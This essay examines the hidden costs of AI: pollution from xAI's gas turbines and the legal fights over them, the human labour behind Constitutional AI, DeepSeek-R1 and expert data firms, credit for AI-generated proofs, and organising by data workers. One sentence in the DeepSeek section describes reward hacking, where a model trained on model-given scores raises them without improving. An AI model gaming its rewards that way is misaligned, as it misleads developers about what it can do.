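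In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis modelled how the turbines' pollution would spread and concluded that fine particles would rise by about 1 percent. Satellite data showed no significant change in particle levels. But the model used emissions xAI had reported, and the ground measurements confirming its results came from the city's two days of tests.

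TIME asked the University of Tennessee to examine satellite records of nitrogen dioxide. Average levels had risen by 3 percent and the peak near the data centre by 79 percent. The peak is a single reading, so it is weak evidence of a trend, and a nearby public power station that was also running harder may have contributed. Nobody has shown that the first Colossus did much measurable damage to the air, but its effect was not properly measured.

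At Southaven the evidence is much stronger. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a NASA instrument that records nitrogen dioxide every daylight hour. It compares the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with air 10 to 20 kilometres away, and then with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026 the extra nitrogen dioxide equalled about half the previous local average. In data from a second satellite, the rise was the most unusual among 656 American urban locations in any year since 2020. The rise grew as turbines arrived, extended downwind and was strongest in light winds, as expected of pollution from a single site.

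About 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Three quarters of them are Black and 27 percent are poor. Two thirds live in Tennessee, so they have no vote in the state that exempted the turbines. The nearest official monitor for the gas is 25 kilometres away, outside the affected area. The satellites measure nitrogen dioxide in the whole lower atmosphere, so they can't show whether the air at street level breaks the legal limit.

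Two teams' estimates of the turbines' emissions differ by a factor of four. Qiang and colleagues based theirs on a list of the turbines, typical emissions for each model and the hours each one ran. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated emissions from the plume. They tested their method on seven power stations that measure emissions at their own chimneys, found that its estimates were too low, and multiplied their results by 1.78.

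| Source of the figure | Nitrogen oxides, kilograms an hour |
|---|---|
| Permit limits for 41 permanent turbines at the site | 47 |
| NAACP's complaint: the most that the first 27 turbines could emit | about 176 |
| Qiang and colleagues: average, April to July 2026 | 216 |
| Gauld and colleagues: average after February 2026 | 870, give or take 165 |

Gauld and colleagues' estimate would be 489 even without the correction. Gas deliveries to the site fit the lower figure better, unless the turbines pollute far more than similar ones have in tests. By either estimate, the temporary turbines emit several times what the state allows the permanent plant to emit.

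Qiang and colleagues calculate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, from fine particles that form as the exhaust drifts. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate would mean about 18. More than 80 percent of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, and half occur more than about 150 kilometres away. But people living near the turbines in Southaven breathe most of the nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate asthma.

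Nearly all of this harm comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a device that uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. With it, the turbines emit less nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity than the regional grid does. Over a single temporary stay, the device costs more than the harm it prevents, but over 30 years on a new turbine, it prevents harm worth about one and a half times its cost. The turbines' owner writes them off over 25 years, so calling them temporary makes the device look like a waste of money when it is worth installing.

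### Regulators and courts

In March 2026 Mississippi gave xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines with these controls. Building them took longer than planned, and the company kept adding temporary turbines, only 14 of which had the controls by late July. Nguyen (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* that the company agreed with the regulator that month to remove all 69 by 2027. According to records that Gauld and colleagues used, the earliest date for any turbine to leave was 18 August 2026. If the complaint is right that three arrived on 1 August 2025, those three had been there longer than the 12 months by then.

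The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a violation lasting a year. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case in order to have it dismissed. The governor, Tate Reeves, urged the court to "protect these vital state and national interests" and cited about $20 billion of investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. A defence official warned that cutting the data centre's power would hold back the armed forces. Appealing to national necessity is a familiar way to take a decision out of ordinary politics, and it doesn't explain why the armed forces need turbines without catalysts.

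The court refused the department's request on 19 October. Within days the department filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's attempt to have the case thrown out. She accepted that the regulator had told the company its turbines were exempt, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case can now proceed, and the court has yet to decide on penalties.

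The state's permit board has meanwhile upheld the permit for the permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). xAI could face $6.1 million in fines because the state alleges that it began building without water permits (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026). The company says it is cooperating.

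### What Memphis was promised

Memphis had reasons to want xAI. Its county had the largest population decline in the nation in 2024, and cities in Tennessee, which has no income tax, depend on property taxes. xAI did not ask for a tax reduction, and officials expected it to pay at least $25 million a year. The mayor proposed spending a quarter of that within five miles of the data centres. Justin Pearson, who represents Boxtown in the state legislature, compared the offer to a bribe and said that residents should not have to accept pollution to get potholes filled.

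The company also promised $35 million for a substation, batteries to steady the grid and renovations at four schools. The most useful promise may be an $80 million plant to treat sewage so the water can be used for cooling. The utility expected the first Colossus to need about a million gallons of water a day, enough for nearly 12 billion queries at Altman's figure for water use per query. The plant would spare the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water, and a steelworks and a power station have also agreed to use its water. Sarah Houston, who runs the group Protect Our Aquifer, called it a "huge step in the right direction" but asked who would run it if xAI left.

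By the summer of 2025 xAI had started work on the plant, and the chamber said that half the turbines at the first site were gone. The promise that the turbines would be temporary has proved the least reliable, because the company repeated the arrangement in Southaven with almost twice as many turbines.

Jobs are the weakest part of the case for the data centres. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that six data centres there should create 100 jobs, presumably not counting builders. The investment is $20 billion, or $200 million a job. SpaceXAI's neighbours do benefit from the company making its own electricity, because they don't have to pay for new power lines. In Louisiana, by contrast, the utility Entergy admitted in October that ordinary customers might have to cover part of a $20 billion bill for supplying Meta.

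### Mines and chip factories

The power station is only the part of the hardware that people in Memphis can see. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), the researcher Kate Crawford describes AI as an extractive industry and starts at a lithium mine in Nevada. She follows the supply chain through the rare earth mines of Inner Mongolia and the tin mines of Indonesia, where people who will never own the finished machine live with the damage. Colossus 2 held about 770,000 specialised chips by July 2026. Most chips of this kind come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and the company used about 8 percent of the island's electricity in 2023.

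Crawford's account is better at showing where materials come from than how much of the damage is due to AI. Most lithium goes into car batteries and nearly every electronic device contains tin solder, so the mines would stay open without AI. Her point about omission still holds, because an energy figure for one query leaves out mining and manufacture.

### Whether the energy use is still hidden

Few people could now believe that AI needs no physical infrastructure. Harress reports that voters across the United States rejected data centres in the elections of 3 November 2026. Southaven residents have also sued xAI over the noise. The word "cloud" and the per-query figures did not prevent this opposition. People can hear a turbine from their bedrooms and, unlike a labeller in Nairobi, they can vote in the country where the company operates.

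But the details that would let them argue with the company are still hard to get. Hourly emissions from the Southaven turbines are not publicly reported, and many of the deals behind Mississippi's data centres are secret. In autumn 2026 Harress's publication, The Mississippi Independent, asked the company, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator whether xAI planned another data centre on the site of a Spam factory. None of them answered. Musk then announced on X, the social network he owns, that the data centre was on course to open in December.

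## Claims that AI no longer needs human labour

AI companies may eventually manage without annotators. Since 2022, developers have trained models on other models' judgements, on problems that a computer can mark, and on model-written text. If these methods replace data workers altogether, the complaint that accounts of AI hide human labour will soon apply only to the past.

### Ten principles in place of the raters

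*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic kept the reward model of human feedback training but replaced the people who judged which answers were harmful. Such training had typically used tens of thousands of human judgements. Anthropic instead used about ten written principles, which it called a constitution.

The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it requests such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, which it usually answered. They then told it to criticise its answer using a principle picked at random, and to rewrite it. After several rounds, they trained the model on the final versions. The retrained model then wrote two answers to each request, and a model chose the better one according to a principle. A reward model learned from those choices what counted as harmless.

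Anthropic's method removes a task close to the worst of the Nairobi job, reading two horrible answers and marking the less horrible one, and nobody should want that work back. But paid online workers had written the harmful requests by trying to bait earlier models into saying terrible things. People also still judged which answers were helpful, and they compared the finished assistants, preferring the new one to those trained on human judgements of harm. Anthropic's summary accurately says that it used no human labels "identifying harmful outputs", but readers who overlook that qualification may think the model was trained without human labour.

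Bai and colleagues acknowledged that somebody had to choose the principles. They had chosen theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research and thought a wider group should redo them. They also warned that automating supervision might obscure how decisions get made. But they made a good argument for written principles, which is that people can read ten principles and object to any of them, but cannot take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of private ratings. Replacing workers with a model can therefore make a decision easier to argue about, provided the company publishes the principles.

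### Problems with an answer key

Mathematics needs no rater at all if somebody already knows the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to train a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program compared each final result with the correct one and gave it 1 or 0. Training then pushed the model towards the answers that had done better than the others in the group. Leaving aside a separate mark for format, the size of the push for an answer with reward r was

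A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the question provides no difference to learn from.

DeepSeek trained a model by automatically marking its answers, with 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. A person marking one a minute would have needed 89,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without annotators writing worked solutions for it to copy.

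However, people had written most of the questions. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs that programmers had reported in real software, and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The model learns nothing from questions that are too easy or too hard, so DeepSeek needed problems at many levels of difficulty, which generations of examiners had already written.

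The programming contests posed another difficulty because their websites keep the tests secret. DeepSeek had an older model write new tests, discarded any that rejected a program known to be correct, and kept those that caught programs known to be faulty. Those programs were contestants' submissions, so DeepSeek used their wrong answers as well as their correct ones.

R1-Zero was also hard to read and drifted between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek hired annotators to rewrite some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model then used their versions as examples to generate more, which people checked. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would prefer this. The researchers admit that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and they attribute its vivid reasoning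 mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". Annotators therefore helped create the impression that the machine thinks for itself. The author list names the two researchers who led the labelling, but the description of the annotators' work doesn't give the number of annotators.

DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a model learning to reason needs "the provision of hard reasoning questions", a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than mass annotation by people. They are probably right about annotation, but the word "provision" obscures the work of producing the questions.

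### Text that a model wrote

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model, such as the rewritten reasoning. DeepSeek also used its earlier model V3 to judge pairs of answers. V3 compared each pair four times in shuffled order, and the researchers kept only the 66,000 pairs on which it had a clear preference. OpenAI's 40 contractors made the same kind of comparison for InstructGPT in 2022, so V3 did almost exactly the work they had done. People still wrote V3's instructions, and the questions came from public collections and from users who had agreed to share theirs.

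V3 had in turn learned from web pages, and DeepSeek noticed that OpenAI's models had written many of the answers on those pages. Because OpenAI's raters had shaped those models, human judgement can pass from one company's model to another's, while the people who supplied it are paid only once.

Scores from a model are less dependable than an answer key, because long training on them leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model raises its scores without getting better. DeepSeek therefore used scores from models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. For tasks with no reliable check, such as writing, it still paid annotators. *AI's Somewhat Hidden Secret* (UCLA Anderson Review, 2024) reported that researchers also worry that models trained on other models' text become generic and biased, and it predicted that people would stay involved in preparing data.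 People are still involved, but in many cases they are not the ones who did the work before.

### Writing the answer key for everything else

A computer can check whether a program runs and verify a formal proof line by line. TechSpot points out that this kind of training is harder where correctness is less clear-cut, as in creative work or ethics. It is also hard in most office jobs, because no test settles whether a financial analysis is good. AI companies have responded by paying professionals to write tests for such work.

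凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature from the American site The Verge, follows a woman who uses the name Katya because she fears retaliation. After losing her content marketing job to ChatGPT, she got work through Mercor, a San Francisco firm that recruits professionals for AI developers, following an interview with an AI called Melvin. She joined several hundred people who invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and someone else reviewed it afterwards. A model can use such a list to grade thousands of new answers without further work from Katya.

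Mercor's managers referred to the customer only as "the client". One worker had to install monitoring software on her computer. She liked the work, which was interesting and paid well, but the project stopped after two days.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match companies with engineers abroad. AI developers kept asking whether it could find people to produce training data, so it changed its business to do that. *Mercor*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates the company's gross revenue, which includes the money Mercor passes on to the experts who produce the data.

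| Date | Mercor's gross revenue, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million |
| End of 2025 | $760 million |
| June 2026 | $2 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion |

In the same months that models were proving famous theorems, spending with Mercor rose to about four times its rate at the end of 2025. That increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI no longer needs human labour.

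Its rival Surge AI had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. Sacra's *Surge AI* describes the company as highly capital-efficient, with 130 full-time employees and about 50,000 contractors. Its revenue is nearly $11 million per employee, but only about $28,000 per worker when contractors are included. The founder, Edwin Chen, owns 75 percent of the company. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Surge expected reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for R1-Zero, to increase demand for carefully labelled data.

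Developers also buy simulated workplaces, usually called training environments, for software agents that carry out long tasks. An environment might contain a fake inbox and accounting system, and an angry customer whom the company has charged twice. The agent tries to resolve the complaint, and a program checks whether it sent the right refund to the right account. Someone who has worked in accounts has to invent the customer, add the complications and decide what counts as success.

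Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* surveys this kind of testing, counting only public tests of AI agents that models have not yet mastered. Only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five test questions, and the tests covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5 percent. Mercor sells the missing tests, so it has an interest in showing a large gap, and the map leaves out tests that laboratories have commissioned privately. Even with a generous allowance for private tests, there would still be a lot of work that people have yet to write down.

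Training robots has created a more menial kind of job. Language models could learn from the web, but the web has little first-person footage of people folding towels. In November 2025 the Los Angeles Times described workers in Karur, a town in southern India, who wore head-mounted cameras and repeatedly folded hand towels to produce training video for robots. As in the earliest AI data work, a company in a rich country pays people in a poorer one to do a repetitive task.

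### Four hundred dollars an hour

The new experts can earn far more than OpenAI's labellers at Sama in Nairobi, who took home less than $2 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open positions on dozens of platforms, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour.

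Most of these jobs are closed to the labellers, however. Although 96 percent of the positions were remote, only 18 percent were open to people anywhere in the world. Rates for similar work also vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, reports that in law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour to American residents and a company called Volga Partners advertised $24. Advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone gets or how much of the work is unpaid.

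The word "expert" covers people in very different positions, including some, such as a lawyer earning $400 an hour, who are clearly not sweatshop workers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found laid-off professionals, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs earning extra at night, and new graduates with advanced degrees who couldn't find anything else. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) lists doctors, lawyers and social workers among Mercor's recruits.

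Workers' satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are treated. Researchers at UCLA's Anderson management school surveyed 934 people who did small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Full-time workers spent longer looking for tasks and took fewer breaks than part-timers, yet rated the platform as fairer. The researchers suspected that the full-timers had worse alternatives, or none.

Companies can also drop experts easily. In November 2025 Mercor ended a large project for Meta that employed thousands of contractors. Some of them told Business Insider, in *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, that Mercor then offered them similar work for less money. They had been analysing videos from Instagram and Facebook and expected the project to last until December. "You don't just dump thousands of people," said one contractor quoted in VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made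 billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Katya had been saving for the deposit on a flat when her project ended. When Mercor next offered her work, on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

Mercor's contractors have also sued the company. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* counted at least seven class actions by 23 April 2026, after a breach that allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. According to Law in Action, a legal blog openly hostile to Mercor, the plaintiffs in one suit, filed on 21 April, allege that the company shared with clients what it saw on contractors' computers and used candidates' recorded interviews to train AI models. If the interview allegation is true, some rejected applicants had already worked for Mercor without pay.

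### The generalists

Annotators without a specialist qualification have fared worse than the lawyers. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 of them, a third of its annotation team, and said it would hire many more specialists. That month WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, one of Google's contractors, had let go more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products. Some suspected that their ratings were being used to train a system to do the rating. In July, Scale AI had cut 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors.

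Automation doesn't explain all of these job cuts. Scale had just sold nearly half of the company to Meta, and some of Meta's rivals took their business elsewhere. xAI was replacing one kind of worker with another. But a model can now do much of the easy comparing and labelling, and the companies have little reason to give that work back to people.

The objection is right about much of the work in the earlier cases, but not about human labour in general. Spending on human work could still collapse, since Mercor's experts write tests so that models can eventually do the work without them. Mercor's revenue shows only that spending hasn't collapsed yet.

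Even if AI does stop needing human labour, workers' claims over past treatment would still stand. A person who labelled abusive content in 2021 for less than a receptionist's wage was underpaid, even if a model later took over the job. The loss of the work affects what a government should do next, such as whether to regulate annotation platforms or retrain the people leaving them.

### Theorems

On some tasks, AI really has done the work. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A water company might use one to decide which pipes to lay between villages. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, and it doesn't rely on random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such a method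 for decades. The three researchers wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. No hidden call-centre workers supplied the ideas, whereas people secretly typed in the orders for Nate's shopping app.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, crediting them to "OpenAI" and naming no human authors. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

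Critics of the industry who reply that a person must have been behind it somewhere are confusing three questions. The first is who did the task, and for the spanning tree the answer is the model. The second is who made the model able to do it. Many people did, including OpenAI's engineers, the people who wrote and checked training problems, and the researchers whose papers the model learned from. In 1995 three computer scientists found a method as fast as the model's that relies on random choices, and in 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close to that speed without them. The third question is who should get the credit and the money, and the first two answers don't settle it.

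People still had to check what OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory had proved. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that its pure quantum form is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The company gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it while they checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid. The hard part for them was determining whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's formal statement was a little too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

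The committee therefore accepted the result, acting as what DeepSeek's researchers had called a reliable verifier. Others have found this work hard too. Mohammed Abouzaid, co-founder of First Proof, a project that sets research problems for AI systems, told Harvard FAS that one of its main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier human work that the construction builds on. Credit matters more in mathematics than it might elsewhere, because copyright doesn't cover theorems and mathematicians can't charge for the use of their results. They get jobs and grants because other people cite their work, so a missing citation does them some of the harm that a missing wage does to an annotator.

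In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen was pleased to see that an OpenAI proof began where his own paper had stopped, but he found the proof opaque and couldn't tell why anyone would have thought of the approach. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The European Mathematical Society noted in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and models produced the result together.

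Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the same problem with Alpöge, using OpenAI's own software. Smithsonian magazine quotes OpenAI's reply that his prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced its system "in any way, including training". Buckmaster gave much of the credit for his progress to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. OpenAI said it would not claim the million-dollar prize. Outsiders so far have only OpenAI's word about what went into the model, and they need more when a company's customers include people working on the problem it wants to solve.

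Credit for a result can't extend to everyone who contributed indirectly. Mathematicians don't thank their algebra teachers in every paper, and an annotator who once rated a chatbot's poems has no claim to authorship of the spanning tree algorithm. She does have a claim to fair pay and to an honest description of how the model was made. People whose results a proof uses directly have a claim to be cited in it, just as they would if a person had written it. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, lists missing attribution among the risks of AI in mathematics.

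Mathematicians who use AI have shown that it is practical to disclose which parts of a paper came from a machine. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), on a two-dimensional problem related to OpenAI's, states that the main ideas were human and lists by number the seven lemmas and propositions that OpenAI's models proved.

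## What happened when data workers organised

Mathematicians who want credit from OpenAI can ask for it under their own names, but many data workers have signed agreements that forbid them to say what they do or for whom. Some have still gone public in the past few years and formed their own organisations. If hiding data work keeps it out of politics, making it visible should by now have improved pay, contracts or safety for at least some workers.

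### Ten trainers and their contact lists

Ephantus Kanyugi finished an economics degree in Kenya in 2016 and couldn't find a job in finance. He sold clothes on the street until a friend told him about CloudFactory, where he labelled data for about 20,000 shillings a month and spent nearly half of that getting to work. Arets reports in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that Kanyugi found the platform Remotasks in 2020. It paid him $10 to $20 an hour at first, but rates fell as more people signed up, and he remembers later working three hours for $2.

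At the end of 2023 he and nine other data workers formed a collective. They wanted a trade union, but found that difficult in Kenya, so in February 2025 they launched the Data Labelers Association instead. All the founders had been trainers. They had taught thousands of new labellers and still had their contact details, which matters because labellers may never meet their colleagues.

Kenyan data workers drew much of their encouragement to organise from Germany. In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua describes a workshop in Nairobi in August 2024 where she and her colleagues met content moderators from Essen, who had won screen breaks and special glasses against eye strain. German law lets employees elect a works council that the employer must deal with. Kenyans paid by the task could organise as the Essen workers had, but they did not have the same legal rights.

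The association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had about 800 within a few months. AFP gave the same figure that October, so either growth had slowed or the count had not been updated. Sama alone employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya at the time. Kanyugi says most members keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms. They can still give evidence to ministers, but secrecy makes it hard to organise a strike.

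The association has won attention. It has spoken at conferences, joined the campaign against Kenya's 2024 outsourcing bill and dealt directly with the ministries responsible for labour and technology. But Kinyua wrote four months after the launch that "visibility doesn't automatically translate to structural change".

Its main product is a code of conduct for employers, covering pay, sick leave and maternity leave. WageIndicator (2025), a foundation that collects wage data, helped with the section on pay. At a meeting in Nairobi that July, people worried that companies would use a minimum standard to justify paying less. By November a conference biography, *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (2025), credited Kinyua with helping develop Kenya's first model contract and voluntary code for AI data workers.

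A voluntary code binds only the firms that choose to follow it. Kanyugi says CloudFactory was willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. These would be real gains, but he describes only an offer. In March 2026, Koebler found the association still campaigning for better pay and mental health care, as it had at its launch (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026).

One difficulty is proving what workers earn. The association has shown journalists screenshots showing that workers received nothing for about 20 hours of work. According to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both accounts could be true if Scale counts only the hours it allows for a task. WageIndicator created its *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*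 because there was so little data to settle such disputes.

Kenya's Cabinet adopted an outsourcing policy and set up a committee on AI in July 2026, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*. Outsourcing is plainly a political subject in Kenya. But President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in outsourcing and related services, so his government has little reason to make outsourcing more expensive.

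### Workers as researchers

Milagros Miceli now leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which a worker picks the problem, questions colleagues and decides whether to publish a report, a comic, a film or a podcast. Academics who study data workers usually choose the questions, conduct the interviews and put their own names on the result, and Miceli's earlier study of labelling instructions in Latin America roughly followed that pattern. The project is modelled on the Marxist "workers' inquiry". Marx drew up a questionnaire of about a hundred questions for French workers in 1880.

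By its own account, the Data Workers' Inquiry covers nine countries on five continents. Mophat Okinyi, who had labelled abusive content for OpenAI at Sama, studied what happened to Kenyans when Remotasks closed thousands of African accounts in March 2024. Alexis Chávez examined Amazon Mechanical Turk's practice of paying some workers in gift cards. This ties them to Amazon and is especially bad for people whose national currency is collapsing. Roukaya al-Hammada interviewed Syrian refugees in Lebanon, and her title quotes one of them: "If I had another job, I would not accept data annotation tasks."

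Michael Geoffrey Asia, now the association's secretary general, gives the most surprising account. He spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for an AI company, then worked a second job posing as AI sex bots in messages to customers who thought they were talking to a machine. He told Koebler that he switched between male and female characters as the software required, and that the work damaged his marriage and his health. This is ghost work in the strict sense, and an outsider would have struggled to find it if he had not described it.

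The project asks academics to defer to workers' "epistemic authority", on the grounds that only workers fully know what data work involves. This holds for what a night shift is like, but not for the terms of an employer's contract with its client. The labellers in Nairobi knew what they were paid, but the evidence that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour came from documents a journalist obtained. Individual accounts also cannot show how common an abuse is, though they are very useful for deciding what researchers should count.

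In October 2026 the Data Labelers Association and Planetary AI, a project in Edinburgh, launched guidelines for researchers and journalists. ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026) describes them as a response to "recurring harms" that data workers had suffered while helping with studies and news stories.

### An international network

The newest organisation, Data Workers United, held its first meeting online in late November 2026, with more than a hundred people. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that it brings together workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States. The research institute DAIR, where Miceli works, and the Berlin organisation Superrr support them. A philanthropic body in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam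 funds Data Workers United.

The network plans to spend the next two years on training, contact between workers and help with labour disputes, and may hold a world congress in autumn 2027. It is far too early for results. As examples to follow, the network cites works councils in Germany at TikTok and the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus, the Kenyan association, and the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. All but the Kenyan association are in Europe, where the workers had employers they could strike against or negotiate with.

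### Silence clauses and the bench

At the November meeting, someone asked how to organise where no community exists yet. A colleague from Venezuela advised people to start talking to others and collecting information, which non-disclosure agreements forbid. An organiser first asks workers whom they work for and what they are paid, and a worker who has signed such an agreement can't safely answer. A company rarely needs to sue her, since it can close her account. American law protects employees who discuss their pay with one another, but not independent contractors.

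A firm that uses short contracts can get rid of workers who organise without dismissing them, because it can let their contracts run out. Fairwork, the Oxford project that scores companies on labour standards, interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers for its 2025 assessment. In October 2025 Sama gave no annotator a permanent contract, however long they had worked there. Between contracts it "benched" people, leaving them to wait unpaid for a renewal that might not come.

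At Appen's site in Cavite, in the Philippines, Fairwork found a practice similar to the bench, called Mandatory Time Off. If a client withdraws its work, staff stay at home without pay. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, but one annotator said hers had lasted months. Nearly half of the workers surveyed had been there for three years or more, and none of them had a permanent contract. Asked about workloads, one worker said managers always replied, "The client is the client; they pay us."

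The client can also move the work, as Google did after raters at Appen asked for more money and as Meta did with Sama. Workers in one country can't do much about this, because workers in Manila may accept a rate that workers in Nairobi refuse. This is the best practical argument for an international network.

Fewer cases of retaliation are documented than the fear of it would suggest, partly because the workers often can't be named. One member of the Kenyan association told Computer Weekly that she lost her job after speaking up for colleagues. The article doesn't name the firm, so there is no response from it to compare with her account. The Data Workers' Inquiry says that Sama unlawfully laid off Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who moderated content for Meta, for trying to form a union. Sama denies wrongdoing over its moderation work, and the Kenyan courts have yet to rule on a similar claim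 that Daniel Motaung brought in 2022.

An Appen annotator in Cavite, whom Fairwork calls Carlos, said he had seen people "let go after they complained". But workers there generally thought Appen's policies against retaliation were effective, and Fairwork gave the company full marks for fair management. At Sama, workers said that when they asked for more pay or shorter hours, managers told them they could quit. In response, Sama promised not to consider complaints when deciding whether to renew contracts. It had also adopted a policy recognising the right to join a union, but it did not recognise any union.

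### What firms changed for a better score

Fairwork gives a company up to ten points, two each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A missing point means Fairwork couldn't find enough evidence to award it, not that it proved a breach. Before publishing, Fairwork sends the company a provisional score and a list of suggested changes, and the company can improve its score by making them.

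The Oxford Internet Institute published the platforms' 2023 scores, and Fairwork scored them again in 2025. The criteria changed slightly in between, and Sama's assessment used a separate version for AI suppliers.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform | 1 | 8 |
| Sama | 5 | 3 |
| Appen's online platform | 3 | 3 |
| Remotasks | 1 | 2 |
| Upwork | 2 | 1 |
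| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | 0 |

Fairwork counted 56 changes across 16 platforms, which it thinks will affect about two million workers. The largest improvement came from a regional company that rewrote its terms of service. The big American platforms changed little, and no platform earned Fairwork's point for collective bargaining. Appen did cut the number of unpaid tests that applicants had to take, which was a small gain in pay.

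Fairwork first gave Sama a score of zero, then raised it to five after Sama promised 24 changes. Two years later Fairwork lowered the score to three. It could not confirm seven of the promises and now counted only changes already in practice, so the lower score doesn't by itself show that conditions had worsened. Sama refused to let Fairwork visit its offices or survey all its staff.

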